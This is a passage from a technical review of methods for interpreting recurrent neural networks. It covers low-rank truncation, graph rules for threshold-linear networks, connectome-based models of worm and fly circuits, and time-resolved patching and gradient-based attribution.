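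The two largest singular components were strongly related to position, and a network truncated to rank 5 still earned over 75% of the rewards. Reaching 99% required rank 224 or more. The gap between low-rank networks and the full network was larger at unfamiliar speeds. When speeds were halved, even a rank-128 network earned no rewards on uncued trials. When speeds were doubled, low-rank networks stopped in the wrong place, and matching the full network's accuracy again required a rank above 128.

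Hawes and Nolan explain this as error correction. They moved the agent at constant speed and then changed its speed for a single step. Activity in the two leading components briefly represented the wrong position, but the full network corrected the error on the next step. When they cut the matrix to rank 2 just before that step, the error remained, and its size and direction depended on where the agent was. The later components carry information about both speed and position, which the network needs to correct the error.

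They also rewrote the weights as connections between components, using a transformation like $Q^\top W Q$ but with singular vectors as the columns. At half speed, removing the connections from later components onto either of the two leading components eliminated uncued rewards, while removing the connections onto later components had almost no effect.

A separate experiment altered the activity and left the weights alone. Their low-dimensional activity clamp works as follows at every time step:

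1. Project the hidden state onto its principal components.
2. Set chosen components to fixed values, such as zero.
3. Convert the result back into activities for all the units, and use those for both the output and the next step.

Clamping the first two components to values typical of the reward zone made the agent stop all along the track. Clamping them to values typical of positions far from the zone kept it from stopping at all. These components therefore control behaviour, but they aren't sufficient for it. The sixth component explains only 4.1% of the variance, yet setting it to zero reduced uncued performance by 93%. Activity stayed within its normal range during this test, so the drop wasn't simply caused by forcing the network into an unnatural state.

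The clamp also puts the figure of 224 in perspective. The agent earned over 99% of rewards with only the first 15 principal components free to vary, and needed more than 35 at unfamiliar speeds. If $P$ projects onto the components that remain free and $\mu$ is the average state, the recurrent drive in the clamped network is

$$W\left[\mu + P(h - \mu)\right] = WPh + W(\mu - P\mu).$$

The last term is constant. The clamped network is therefore equivalent to one whose recurrent matrix, $WP$, has rank 15 at most, plus a constant input. So the agent doesn't need 224 dimensions of connectivity at familiar speeds. It needs that many if they have to be the largest singular components. The same gap appears in the other studies:

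| Network | Rank needed with the largest singular components | Rank needed when activity guides the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent decisions (Valente and colleagues) | 4 or 5, and much higher with other training settings | 1 |
| Context-dependent integration (Krause and colleagues) | 88 | 15 |
| Sine waves (Krause and colleagues) | 86 | 29 |
| Reward location, familiar speeds (Hawes and Nolan) | 224 | 15 |

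The studies use different standards for success, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. Hawes and Nolan's main point still holds, because the two dimensions that track position are far too few, and unfamiliar speeds require more dimensions than familiar ones. But their results don't show that the correction needs hundreds of dimensions.

### When to truncate

Truncation is a reasonable way to find a network's main variables and how they interact under its training conditions. But it doesn't explain well why the network is precise or why it works under new conditions, since the discarded components may be responsible for both. Several checks can show whether a truncation has removed too much.

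- **Sample the conditions that the explanation should cover.** Directions chosen from activity at one range of speeds, or in one context, may fail in another.
- **Test a range of ranks.** Performance can fall when a component is added, so success at a single rank may be luck.
- **Compare the hidden states as well as the outputs.** A reduced network can give the right answer by a different route. Its paths should match, and so should its fixed points.
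- **Measure precision, not just success.** Hawes and Nolan also trained an agent to find rewards in a two-dimensional maze. At rank 64 it earned as many rewards as the full network, but its routes were much less efficient and its activity represented position less accurately.
- **Repeat an intervention in the full network.** If weakening a connection or silencing a population changes the reduced network's behaviour, the matching change should do the same in the original.

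Interpreting the individual weights of a fitted network requires particular caution. Valente and colleagues tested their method on rank-one networks whose weights they knew. For context-dependent decisions, the correlation between the true and fitted weights was only 0.57, although the activity matched closely. Any part of $n$ at right angles to both $m$ and the input vectors has no effect on the dynamics, so it can't be inferred from the activity. When Valente and colleagues removed that part from both the true and fitted weight matrices, the correlation rose to 0.99.

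## Predicting dynamics from the connectivity graph

Most of the reductions in the previous section used a network's activity to decide which connections matter. For one family of networks, we can work out many of the fixed points from the connectivity graph alone. *Graph Rules for Recurrent Neural Network Dynamics* (Curto and Morrison, 2023) sets out the theory.

### Networks with two connection strengths

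The family consists of combinatorial threshold-linear networks (CTLNs). The activity $x_i$ of each node follows

$$\dot{x}_i = -x_i + \max\Big(0,\; \sum_j W_{ij}x_j + \theta\Big),$$

where $\theta$ is a positive constant input, the same for every node. The weights depend only on the graph:

$$W_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i = j, \\ -1 + \varepsilon & \text{if there is an edge from } j \text{ to } i, \\ -1 - \delta & \text{if there isn't.} \end{cases}$$

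Each node represents an excitatory neuron surrounded by strong general inhibition. An edge partly cancels that inhibition, so even connected nodes inhibit each other on balance. With the standard values $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the inhibition is 0.75 along an edge and 1.5 where an edge is missing. Each node's activity decays at a rate of 1, which acts as self-inhibition. A node therefore inhibits the nodes it points to less than itself, and all the others more, so activity tends to follow the direction of the edges. The theory requires $\varepsilon < \delta/(1+\delta)$, which prevents two nodes joined by a single one-way edge from being active together at a stable fixed point.

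Like the piecewise-linear networks discussed earlier, a CTLN has at most one fixed point for each set of active nodes, except at special parameter values. A candidate fixed point is valid only if no node outside the set receives a positive net input. An analyst can check each outside node separately, which is why simple rules about graphs are possible.

### A clique and a cycle

Two nodes with edges in both directions form a clique, a set in which every node has an edge to every other. If each node receives an input of 1, their shared activity $x$ at the fixed point satisfies $x = 1 - 0.75x$, so $x$ is about 0.571. The eigenvalues are both negative (−0.25 and −1.75), so the fixed point is stable.

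If we add a third node that is initially silent and has no edges back to the clique, whether it stays silent depends on how many edges it receives.

| Edges from the clique | Net input to the third node | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − 1.5 × 0.571 − 1.5 × 0.571 ≈ −0.71 | Stays off |
| 1 | 1 − 0.75 × 0.571 − 1.5 × 0.571 ≈ −0.29 | Stays off |
| 2 | 1 − 0.75 × 0.571 − 0.75 × 0.571 ≈ +0.14 | Switches on |

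In the last case the clique is no longer a fixed point. The third node strongly inhibits the other two as it becomes active, and the network settles into a state where only the third node is active, with an activity of 1. A node that receives an edge from every member of a clique is a target of that clique.

The one-way cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 has a fixed point where every node has activity $1/3.25 \approx 0.308$, but its eigenvalues are −3.25 and $0.125 \pm 0.65i$, so nearby states spiral outwards. Curto and Morrison cite a theorem that a CTLN has no stable fixed points if its graph has no two-way edges and every node has at least one outgoing edge. They also give bounds on the total activity, which here eventually stays between 0.67 and 1.33. The activity therefore can't settle at a stable fixed point or grow without limit, and in simulations the network ends in a limit cycle in which the nodes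 peak in the order 1, 2, 3.

Adding the three reverse edges turns the cycle into a three-node clique, which is stable with every node at 0.4. The nodes and their input are unchanged, so the edges alone cause the switch from an oscillation to a stable state.

### Counting edges

Both examples follow from one rule. Suppose that each of the $m$ nodes in a set receives exactly $d$ edges from the others in the set. By itself, the set has a fixed point where all its nodes have the same activity,

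$$x = \frac{\theta}{m + \delta(m - d - 1) - \varepsilon d}.$$

An outside node that receives $k$ edges from the set then has a net input of

$$x\,\big[(k - d)(\varepsilon + \delta) - \delta\big].$$

This input is negative if $k$ is at most $d$ and positive if $k$ is larger. The fixed point therefore survives in the whole network exactly when no outside node receives more than $d$ edges from the set. The values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ affect the size of the input but not its sign, so the rule depends only on the graph.

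| Set of nodes | When it has a fixed point in the whole network | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Clique | No outside node receives edges from all its nodes | Stable |
| One-way cycle of three or more | No outside node receives two or more edges from it | Unstable |
| Two or more nodes with no edges among them | None of them has an edge to any other node | Unstable |

Many graphs are less regular than this. *On graphical domination for threshold-linear networks with recurrent excitation and global inhibition* (Curto, 2025) proves a rule that can shrink them. Node $k$ dominates node $j$ if there is an edge from $j$ to $k$ but none back, and every other node with an edge to $j$ also has one to $k$. Removing a dominated node leaves the network's fixed points unchanged. Removing one node can make others dominated, so the rule can be applied repeatedly, and the final graph doesn't depend on the order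 of removal. In the clique with a target, the target dominates both clique nodes. Removing them leaves only the target, which matches the state where the network settled.

### From fixed points to attractors

The fixed points are only part of the dynamics, because a network may also end up in a limit cycle or in chaos. Curto and Morrison predict attractors from core motifs, which are subgraphs that, when isolated from the rest of the network, have just one fixed point, at which all their nodes are active. Cliques and cycles are core motifs. If a core motif's fixed point survives in the whole network, they expect a corresponding attractor. For a clique, the attractor is the fixed point itself, which is stable, while for a cycle it is a limit cycle around the unstable fixed point.

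One of their examples has four nodes. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, and node 4 has no outgoing edges. There are three fixed points. The one with active set {4} is a stable state, and the one with active set {1, 2, 3} gives rise to a limit cycle. The third, with active set {1, 2, 3, 4}, isn't a core motif and sits on the boundary between the two basins, much like the saddles in the three-bit memory.

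Surviving core motifs predicted the correct set of attractors for 9,586 of the 9,608 directed graphs with five nodes. Most of these graphs were easy cases, since in 8,555 of them the only surviving core motifs were cliques. But even if all 22 errors fell among the other 1,053 graphs, the accuracy there would be about 98%. In most of the errors, a core motif had no corresponding attractor.

Dynamics are harder to predict from larger graphs. In a seven-node example, the activity settles into a sequence that includes every node except node 2, even though node 2 receives three edges and two of the other nodes receive only two. The graph determines this sequence, but Curto and Morrison say they have only a limited understanding of how. They also ran a 100-node random network from four starting states. One run ended at a stable fixed point on a three-node clique, two ended in different limit cycles,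 and one still looked chaotic when the simulation stopped. An analyst can't determine from a list of attractors which one a given run will reach, or how long that will take.

Even the list of stable states predicted from the graph can be incomplete. Every clique without a target supports a stable fixed point, and mathematicians conjectured that no other set of nodes does. *A six-neuron counterexample to the target-free clique conjecture* (Geneson, 2026) disproved this with a graph that has 19 of the 30 possible edges among six nodes. All six nodes are active at a stable fixed point, though they don't form a clique. The example needs a very small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta = 1.16\varepsilon$, so the two strengths of inhibition are almost equal.

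Geneson also proved that the conjecture holds for $n$ nodes, again leaving aside special parameter values, if

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\delta}{\delta + n - 2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, this condition allows $\varepsilon$ up to 0.33 for three nodes but only up to about 0.005 for 100. For larger $\varepsilon$, a search for cliques could miss a stable state, unless the graph belongs to a class covered by a separate proof, such as graphs where every edge runs both ways.

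### Why the rules don't transfer to trained networks

Trained networks violate nearly all the assumptions. Their weights take thousands of different values, usually of both signs. Their inputs differ between units and change during a trial, and many networks use tanh units or gates instead of rectifiers. More fundamentally, training usually leaves every weight nonzero. If every nonzero weight counts as an edge, each unit is connected to every other, and all fully connected networks of the same size have the same unweighted graph. Keeping only the strong weights would give a more interesting graph, but as the previous section showed, large components of the weight matrix can be irrelevant and small ones essential.

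Curto's results on domination relax some of the assumptions by allowing each node to have its own $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. They also cover networks with excitatory connections and a single inhibitory node. These networks have the same fixed points as a matching CTLN, although the speed of the inhibition may affect whether those fixed points are stable. The graph rules can also describe groups of neurons. In *Diverse mean-field dynamics of clustered, inhibition-stabilized Hawkes networks via combinatorial threshold-linear networks* (2025), each node is a cluster of spiking neurons, and cliques of clusters correspond to states in which the network lingers.

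With arbitrary weights, however, the graph alone is not enough. *Robust motifs of threshold-linear networks* (2019) uses a stronger form of domination, which requires certain inequalities between the weights to hold. Domination in the graph is necessary for the stronger form but guarantees it only in special cases.

### Modules in trained networks

For a trained network, an analyst can ask a less ambitious question of the graph: do the units fall into groups with different jobs? Network scientists look for such groups with community detection, which divides a graph into modules whose members are more strongly connected to each other than to the rest. A common method, modularity maximisation, searches for the division with the highest value of

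$$Q = \sum_{i,j} (A_{ij} - P_{ij})\, s_{ij},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between $i$ and $j$, $P_{ij}$ is the strength expected by chance, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the two are in the same module and 0 otherwise.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a connection, which could be a weight or the correlation between two units' activities. A weight has a direction and stays fixed after training, whereas a correlation has no direction and can change with the task and the inputs. Two units with no weight between them can be perfectly correlated because a third unit drives both.

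Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024), in *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, compared the two. In their main task, a network receives two noisy stimuli and must report which has the higher average. They applied modularity maximisation to the correlations and found four modules, two of which tracked the accumulated difference between the stimuli, with opposite signs. Cutting one of these two modules' output connections reduced accuracy to nearly zero when stimulus 1 was the right answer and had no effect when stimulus 2 was. Cutting the other's did the reverse.

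That experiment confirms that the outputs use these modules, but it reveals little about how the modules arise. To study this, Tanner and colleagues started with feedforward networks, where the weights largely explain the correlations between units. If two linear units receive the same set of independent inputs with equal variance, their correlation is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. For example, a unit with weights (1, 1) is uncorrelated with a unit with weights (1, −1) and perfectly anticorrelated with one with weights (−1, −1).

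This approach failed in the recurrent networks, where the similarity between two units' recurrent weights poorly predicted the correlation between their activities. The similarity between their rows of the Jacobian was a better predictor. Across 50 networks trained on each task, its correlation with the activity correlations averaged 0.13 for the two-stimulus task and 0.18 for a go/no-go task when the Jacobian was computed near fixed points. Averaging the Jacobian along the network's actual paths raised these figures to 0.40 and 0.27. A correlation of 0.40 corresponds to only 16% of the variance.

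The improvement also can't occur in every kind of recurrent network. In the tanh network of the first section, each row of the Jacobian is a row of $W$ multiplied by a positive number. This scaling doesn't change the angles between rows, so the two measures would be identical.

The input weights were more informative. In one network, the similarity between recurrent units' input weights had a correlation of 0.51 with the correlations in their activity. Tanner and colleagues then grouped units by their input weights and cut the positive recurrent connections within one group at a time. On average across 100 networks, a strong signal for the group's matching stimulus then left the state closer to the decision boundary than before, while a signal for the other stimulus had about the same effect. This is better evidence for modules than the first experiment, because the groups came from the weights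 and the cuts damaged the recurrent dynamics.

Two things limit what an analyst can conclude from such modules. Modularity maximisation assigns every unit to exactly one module, even if the units' roles vary continuously. Also, in a network trained on both tasks, the modules changed enough with the task that Tanner and colleagues could identify the task from them. The weights were the same for both tasks, so no single division of the weight graph could match both sets of modules.

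### The worm's command circuit

Analysts of an artificial network know its weights, biases and activation functions. A connectome, or map of the connections in a nervous system, shows which neurons connect and how many synapses they share, but usually not how strongly each synapse acts or how each neuron responds to its input.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has the best-known connectome. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fixed Point Attractor Theory Bridges Structure and Function in C. elegans Neuronal Network*, used it to look for fixed points. Without external input, their model of a neuron's membrane potential is

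$$\tau\dot{x}_i = -x_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,\sigma(x_j - \theta) + \sum_j g_{ij}(x_j - x_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is a steep S-shaped function, the $w_{ij}$ are the strengths of chemical synapses and the $g_{ij}$ are those of gap junctions, electrical links that pull two neurons' potentials together. They argue that a circuit can have several fixed points if it contains a positive feedback loop dominated by excitatory chemical synapses and the weights are suitable. Among 279 neurons, they counted 34 with synapses onto themselves and 252 pairs linked in both directions by chemical synapses alone. The graph can only provide candidates, though, because a loop that is too weak stores nothing, like the one-unit memory with a weight below 1.

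Liu and colleagues then examined the command circuit, five left-right pairs of neurons that control whether the worm moves forward or backward. The model had three fixed points. In one, the AVB pair is active, which matches forward movement. In another, the AVA and AVE pairs are strongly active, which matches backward movement. In the third, all ten neurons are at rest. They calculated which fixed points would disappear if each pair were removed, and then destroyed the same neurons in real worms with a laser.

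| Pair removed | Fixed point lost in the model | Effect in the worm |
|---|---|---|
| AVA | Backward | Slower backward movement |
| AVE | Backward | Slower backward movement |
| AVB | Forward | Slower forward movement |
| AVD | None | Mild |
| PVC | None | Mild |

The match is good, but the predictions relied on the wiring and on weights adjusted by hand, with synapses made excitatory within the forward and backward groups and inhibitory between them. A circuit built this way is likely to have one active state per group. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are "to some extent arbitrary" and that their goal was to explain the worm's states rather than predict them. Earlier laser experiments had given similar results.

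Synapse counts couldn't determine the connection weights. The AVA and PVC neurons share nearly twice as many gap junctions as the left and right AVA neurons share with each other, yet only the two AVA neurons are active in synchrony. Researchers also disagree about which synapses are excitatory.

The resting state depends even less on the wiring. With the chosen threshold and slope, $\sigma$ is only about 0.00005 at rest, so the neurons receive almost no synaptic input whatever their connections. The same values make the resting state stable in the model, but Liu and colleagues suggest that it is probably unstable in active worms, which would explain why the worms rarely pause.

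### Wiring and influence in the fly

The fruit fly's connectome is far larger than the worm's, and standard graph measures such as path length can be misleading about how easily signals spread through it. Earlier analyses found short paths between almost any two neurons. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* used the connectome to build a linear model of the dynamics and found small, largely independent groups of neurons. Stimulating one group in the model had little effect on the rest. Both findings can be true because the effect of a path is the product of the effects of its connections. If each of three connections passes on a tenth of a change, the path passes on a thousandth. Whether real signals stay as local as in the model has yet to be tested by stimulating neurons.

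The wiring details that matter also depend on the question. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) finds that the number and weight of each neuron's connections govern the fly larva's overall response to input. The exact wiring governs how inputs travel through the network and how activity patterns behave in the mushroom body, a centre for learning. A model could therefore reproduce the overall response well even if many of its individual connections were wrong.

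Sometimes the wiring is enough to form a specific hypothesis. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the connections between neurons to work out which parts of the visual field should drive certain cells in the fly's optic lobe, which processes vision. Seung predicted that six cell types belong to a circuit for seeing form and respond to the local orientation of a stimulus. Experimenters can test this by recording from those cells.

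*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) adds the assumption that the circuit's function is to detect motion. The model used the measured connectivity of 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways. The properties of individual neurons and synapses were unknown, so Lappalainen and colleagues set them by training the network to detect motion in visual scenes. They never fitted the model to neural recordings, but its predicted activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

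This result is stronger than the worm model's because the model was trained on an explicit objective rather than adjusted by hand, and it was compared with many independent experiments. But it depends on choosing the right task, which a connectome doesn't specify. Lappalainen and colleagues also report that the method is more likely to work when neurons are sparsely connected. This makes sense because a missing connection has zero strength whatever the unknown parameters are, so each one rules out some possible mechanisms.

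### What the wiring leaves undetermined

Even a perfect map of a network's wiring may not show whether it has a memory, because that can also depend on unknown parameters. With a gain $g$, which sets how strongly the unit responds to its input, the one-unit memory becomes $h(t+1) = \tanh(g\,w\,h(t))$. If $w = 1.5$ and $g = 0.5$, the slope at zero is 0.75 and the memory fades. If $w$ stays the same but $g = 1$, the slope is 1.5 and the unit stores one bit.

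Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, study this problem in large networks. They give a "student" network exactly the same connections as a "teacher" network, which represents the real brain circuit. The student's other biophysical parameters differ from the teacher's, to represent what a connectome leaves out. They then train the student to reproduce the teacher's activity. They find that the shared wiring is often insufficient to determine the dynamics, even for networks that perform a specific task, so a model with the right connectome and the right task could still predict the wrong activity. The agreement with 26 studies in the fly's motion pathways therefore doesn't guarantee similar success in other systems.

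Recording a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity, as Beiran and Litwin-Kumar explained in a talk to the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024). A student that matched the teacher's activity in those neurons also matched it in the unrecorded ones. This is plausible in a recurrent network because each neuron's activity depends on many others, so a wrong parameter elsewhere will often affect the recorded neurons. Experimenters can also use their theory to choose which neurons to record first to predict the rest most efficiently.

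## Testing circuits by intervening at particular times

Most of the interventions described so far lasted for a whole run. For example, Driscoll and colleagues silenced groups of units throughout each task, and Langdon and Engel changed the weights permanently. Such experiments can show that a unit matters, but not when it matters. Silencing the unit that writes a memory can ruin a network's answers in the same way as silencing the unit that holds it, so separating the two roles requires interventions at particular time steps.

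### Units at particular times

In the unrolled network, each node is one unit at one time step. To intervene on unit $i$ from step $a$ to step $b$, an analyst runs the network normally up to step $a$, overwrites $h_i(t)$ with a reference value $\tilde h_i(t)$ at each step of the window, and lets the network compute everything else. The effect on a performance measure $M$ is

$$s_i(a,b) = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{run with } h_i(t) \leftarrow \tilde h_i(t) \text{ for } a \le t \le b).$$

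In an LSTM, the analyst also has to overwrite the cell state, because otherwise the network uses it to rebuild much of the old activation at the next step.

Activation patching takes its reference values from a second run, and Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to do this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Noising puts a value from a corrupted run, which lacks the relevant signal, into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary. Denoising puts the clean value into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient. Analysts often report the result as a fraction of the gap between the two runs, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. The fraction can fall outside that range because a patch may overshoot or move the output in the wrong direction (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

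### A relay and a memory

Take the one-unit memory with a self-weight of 2, and feed it from a relay unit that copies the input $u$ with a delay of one step:

$$r(t+1) = u(t), \qquad m(t+1) = \tanh(2m(t) + 3r(t)).$$

The memory $m$ starts at −0.957. A single pulse of 1 arrives at step 4, so the relay is 1 at step 5 and 0 at every other step. The memory jumps to 0.795 at step 6 and then settles at 0.957. The output is the memory's value at step 20.

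Setting the relay to zero at step 5 leaves the memory at −0.957 and changes the output by 1.91. Setting it to zero at any other step changes nothing, because it is already zero. The average effect over the 20 steps is therefore 0.096, the same as for a unit whose ablation changes the output by 0.096 at every step. Ablating the relay for the whole run would show that it affects the output, but the step-by-step results are needed to show that it does so only at step 5.

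Averaging over trials can hide the relay too. If the pulse arrives at a different step in each trial, the relay's effect at any given step is zero in most trials. The analyst has to align the trials by when the pulse arrives.

### Choosing the intervention

The replacement value matters in a recurrent network because the network keeps processing whatever it receives. Suppose the relay is at 1 on a fifth of all steps in a dataset, so its mean is 0.2. In a run without pulses, replacing the relay with its mean sends a constant input of 0.6 to the memory. If the window lasts 11 steps or fewer, a memory that started in the low state returns to it afterwards. After 12 steps, the memory has crossed zero and then settles in the high state, so an ablation meant to remove information has stored a bit instead.

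Replacing a unit's activity with its mean can also fail to remove the signal. If the pulse arrives at step 4 in every trial, the relay's average over trials at step 5 is 1, so the replacement leaves the run unchanged.

Ablating the memory itself is also difficult. Setting it to zero puts it exactly on its unstable fixed point, where it would stay forever without noise. If the memory is high in 55% of runs, setting it to its mean puts it at about 0.096, and from there it always climbs to the high state. Unlike zero or the mean, a value resampled from another run is one the memory normally holds.

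In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured how much the choice of replacement matters in Lappalainen and colleagues' trained model of the fly's motion pathways. The model has 604 classes of connection, each linking one cell type to another. In ten trained copies, Dhawan tested every class separately by replacing its current with zero, an average current, or the current from a different stimulus. For the response to a moving grating, only six or seven classes on average were among the 20 most important under all three replacements.

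Dhawan also found that replacing a connection's current with its time average over the same stimulus leaks information about that stimulus to the rest of the network. To avoid this, Dhawan took the average from gratings moving in the three other directions. The leak badly distorted a search for small circuits. When same-stimulus averages replaced the removed connections, the search found sets that reproduced the behaviour in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections, but only three of those sets contained any path from a photoreceptor to the output. When zeros replaced the removed connections, no set of up to 60 connections reproduced the behaviour in any of the ten copies.

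Intervening for a single time step shows precisely when a unit matters, but the rest of the network may undo the effect at the next step. A longer intervention prevents the unit from recovering, but it mixes the effects of several steps and gives the network more time to drift into states it doesn't normally reach. It often helps to run both, because a unit that matters only in long interventions probably holds information that other units can restore.

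An analyst can also intervene on something other than a single unit. For a direction $d$ of length 1, the patched state is

$$h + d\,d^\top(\tilde h - h),$$

which changes the part of the state along $d$ and leaves the rest alone. For a connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$, the analyst adds $W_{ij}(\tilde h_j - h_j)$ to the summed input of unit $i$ only, so every other target of unit $j$ still receives the original value. Groups of units, such as the channels of the Sokoban agent, work in the same way as single units.

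When information is spread over many units, it is often better to intervene on directions in the hidden state than on individual units. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) studies an agent whose episodes typically took around 250 steps to converge. Starting an episode with a hidden state that had already converged cut this to around 50. The time stayed at around 50 when random values replaced everything in that state except the directions ranked highest by canonical correlation analysis, which looks for correlated directions in two sets of data. Those directions are therefore sufficient for the speed-up, but the experiment gives less evidence about how the agent uses them.

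### Effective connectivity along a run

Ablation measures the result of an intervention but not the route by which it reaches the output. For small changes, the Jacobians give that route. If $J_t$ is the Jacobian at step $t$ of an actual run, a small change $\delta$ to the state grows or shrinks according to

$$\delta(t+1) = J_t\,\delta(t).$$

Applying this $k$ times gives

$$\delta(t+k) = J_{t+k-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\,J_t\;\delta(t).$$

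The product is the effective connectivity from step $t$ to step $t+k$. Each path from unit $j$ to unit $i$ through the unrolled graph contributes the product of the momentary influences along it, and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the sum of these contributions. There are usually far too many paths to follow one by one, but multiplying the matrices adds up all their contributions.

In the relay example, the connection from relay to memory always has a weight of 3, but its effective strength is $3(1 - m^2)$, where $m$ is the memory's new value. This strength is 1.10 at the switch and 0.25 while the memory rests in either state. Because both resting states give the same value, an analyst can't use the effective connectivity to tell which bit the memory holds.

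The order of the matrices matters. Suppose that unit 1 can influence unit 2 only at the first step, and unit 2 can influence unit 3 only at the second. A change in unit 1 then reaches unit 3. If the two connections are active in the opposite order, the change does not reach unit 3, although the average Jacobian is the same.

Eigenvalues of single Jacobians can mislead for a similar reason. The matrices

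$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

have no eigenvalues other than zero, and repeating either one wipes out any change within two steps. Alternating them multiplies a change in unit 1 by 9 every two steps. Local eigenvalues like those that Torre and colleagues used to count unstable directions away from the fixed point are therefore reliable over several steps only if the Jacobian changes little in that time.

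Averaging over states is still reasonable for estimating typical one-step influence. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), which tests models of a simulated zebrafish brain, averages the one-step Jacobian over 11 states because the derivatives vanish wherever units saturate. The average can be compared with the simulation's true connections, but it doesn't show the order of events in a run.

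### What derivatives miss

Vanishing derivatives are a serious problem for the unit that stores the answer. Its slope is about 0.17 in either resting state, so less than 0.5% of a small change remains after three steps. Measured by derivatives, the unit's past state has almost no influence on its future state.

But replacing −0.957 with 0.957 at a single step changes the output permanently. The derivative describes the effect of small displacements within a basin, whereas the patch moves the state to the other basin. A unit that stores its bit more reliably resists small changes more strongly, so it looks less important when judged by the derivative.

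The relay has the same problem. Multiplying the Jacobians from step 5 to step 20 gives the relay's influence on the output as about $3 \times 10^{-11}$, but zeroing the relay at step 5 changes the output by 1.91.

Graded memories don't have this problem, because a linear unit with a self-weight of 1 passes on small and large changes in full, so its derivative is exact. Near a basin boundary, the derivative instead overestimates the effect. When the memory is close to zero, changes initially double at every step, so a derivative over several steps can predict an effect far larger than the gap between the two resting states.

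### Cheaper scores from gradients

Derivatives remain attractive because real interventions take a lot of computation. A network of 50 units run for 100 steps has 5,000 combinations of unit and step, and 250,000 combinations of connection and step. Testing every pair of unit and step combinations would take about 12.5 million runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interventions that use values from another input require two runs per test. Conmy and colleagues avoid repeating the second run by storing all its activations. In a recurrent network, an intervention at step $t$ leaves the earlier steps unchanged, so an analyst only has to recompute the steps after it.

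A coarse search reduces the number of tests. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) patches a language model in blocks, each covering one equation in the text and four layers of the model. In a recurrent network, one can similarly test groups of units over long time windows, then divide the blocks that matter into smaller ones. This can miss a block whose parts have opposite effects, such as one in which a unit writes a bit and later erases it.

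Attribution patching is far cheaper. It estimates the effect of a patch as the size of the change multiplied by the derivative:

$$M(\text{patched}) - M(\text{clean}) \approx \left(\tilde h_i(t) - h_i(t)\right)\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_i(t)}.$$

Two forward runs give the activations, and one backward pass gives the derivatives for every unit at every step. The backward pass multiplies the same Jacobians as before, starting from the output.

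In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) tested this approximation on the edges of transformers. Across three tasks, it was better on average than the slower automated search at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. The individual scores were much less accurate. In a small model where they could also run the real patches, the scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were about twice as large as those effects. The method also fails completely when the derivative is zero, so they avoided a common measure of the difference between two output distributions. That measure is at its minimum in the unmodified model, so its gradient there is zero.

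For a patch to the stored bit ten steps before the output, the formula gives an effect of about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, while the true effect is 1.91. Integrated gradients with 20 evenly spaced samples give about 0.0002, which is still far too small. This method averages the derivative over values between the original and the replacement. That path crosses the basin boundary, which should help, but after ten steps nearly all the change comes from starting values very close to zero, and the samples miss that region.

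The gradient methods did much better on the fly model, where Dhawan could compare their scores with real interventions on all 604 connection classes. First-order scores designed for replacement with the held-out average had a mean rank correlation of 0.87 with the true effects of that replacement. Scores designed for zeroing had a correlation of only 0.13 with the same effects, though they were accurate for zeroing. Both versions separated the 20 most important connections from the rest fairly well, but even the scores designed for replacement placed only about 13 of them in the top 20.

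The good correlation may be partly due to the task. The model reports the direction of a moving grating while it is visible, so it probably doesn't have to hold a bit in a saturated state. For networks that store discrete values, gradient scores can provide a first list of candidates. Syed and colleagues recommend testing the edges kept after this step with real patches. An analyst of a memory network should also patch some components with low gradient scores, especially saturated ones, because the first step may otherwise discard the components that store the memory.

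### Time-resolved circuit discovery

*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, combines the two approaches. Ablations within time windows identify the units that matter for the task, and Jacobians computed along the run show how the units' effective connectivity changes. The methods complement each other because ablation can detect a large change that a derivative misses, while the Jacobians suggest the route by which units influence one another, which ablation doesn't show.

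The method was tested on two synthetic tasks with known mechanisms. In a ring attractor network, a local peak of activity, or bump, marks a position on the ring. The method recovered the circuits that hold the bump still, move it smoothly and make it jump. In the other task, a network infers the hidden state of a hidden Markov model from the model's outputs. The circuits the method found decoded the hidden state as well as the full network did, and still worked with added noise. The ring is the stronger test of whether the method finds the right units, because several different subsets of a redundant network might keep enough information to decode the hidden state equally well.

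The method was then applied to networks whose circuits were not known in advance, trained on a flip-flop task in which context determines how inputs affect the memory. Each unit was either excitatory or inhibitory, as most real neurons are. The analysis found separate circuits for holding the memory, switching it and controlling access to it (gating). Recurrent excitation dominated the memory circuit, while inhibitory units took part in switching at transitions. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed stable and the gating circuit reorganised. Averaging over the whole trial would have mixed these circuits together.

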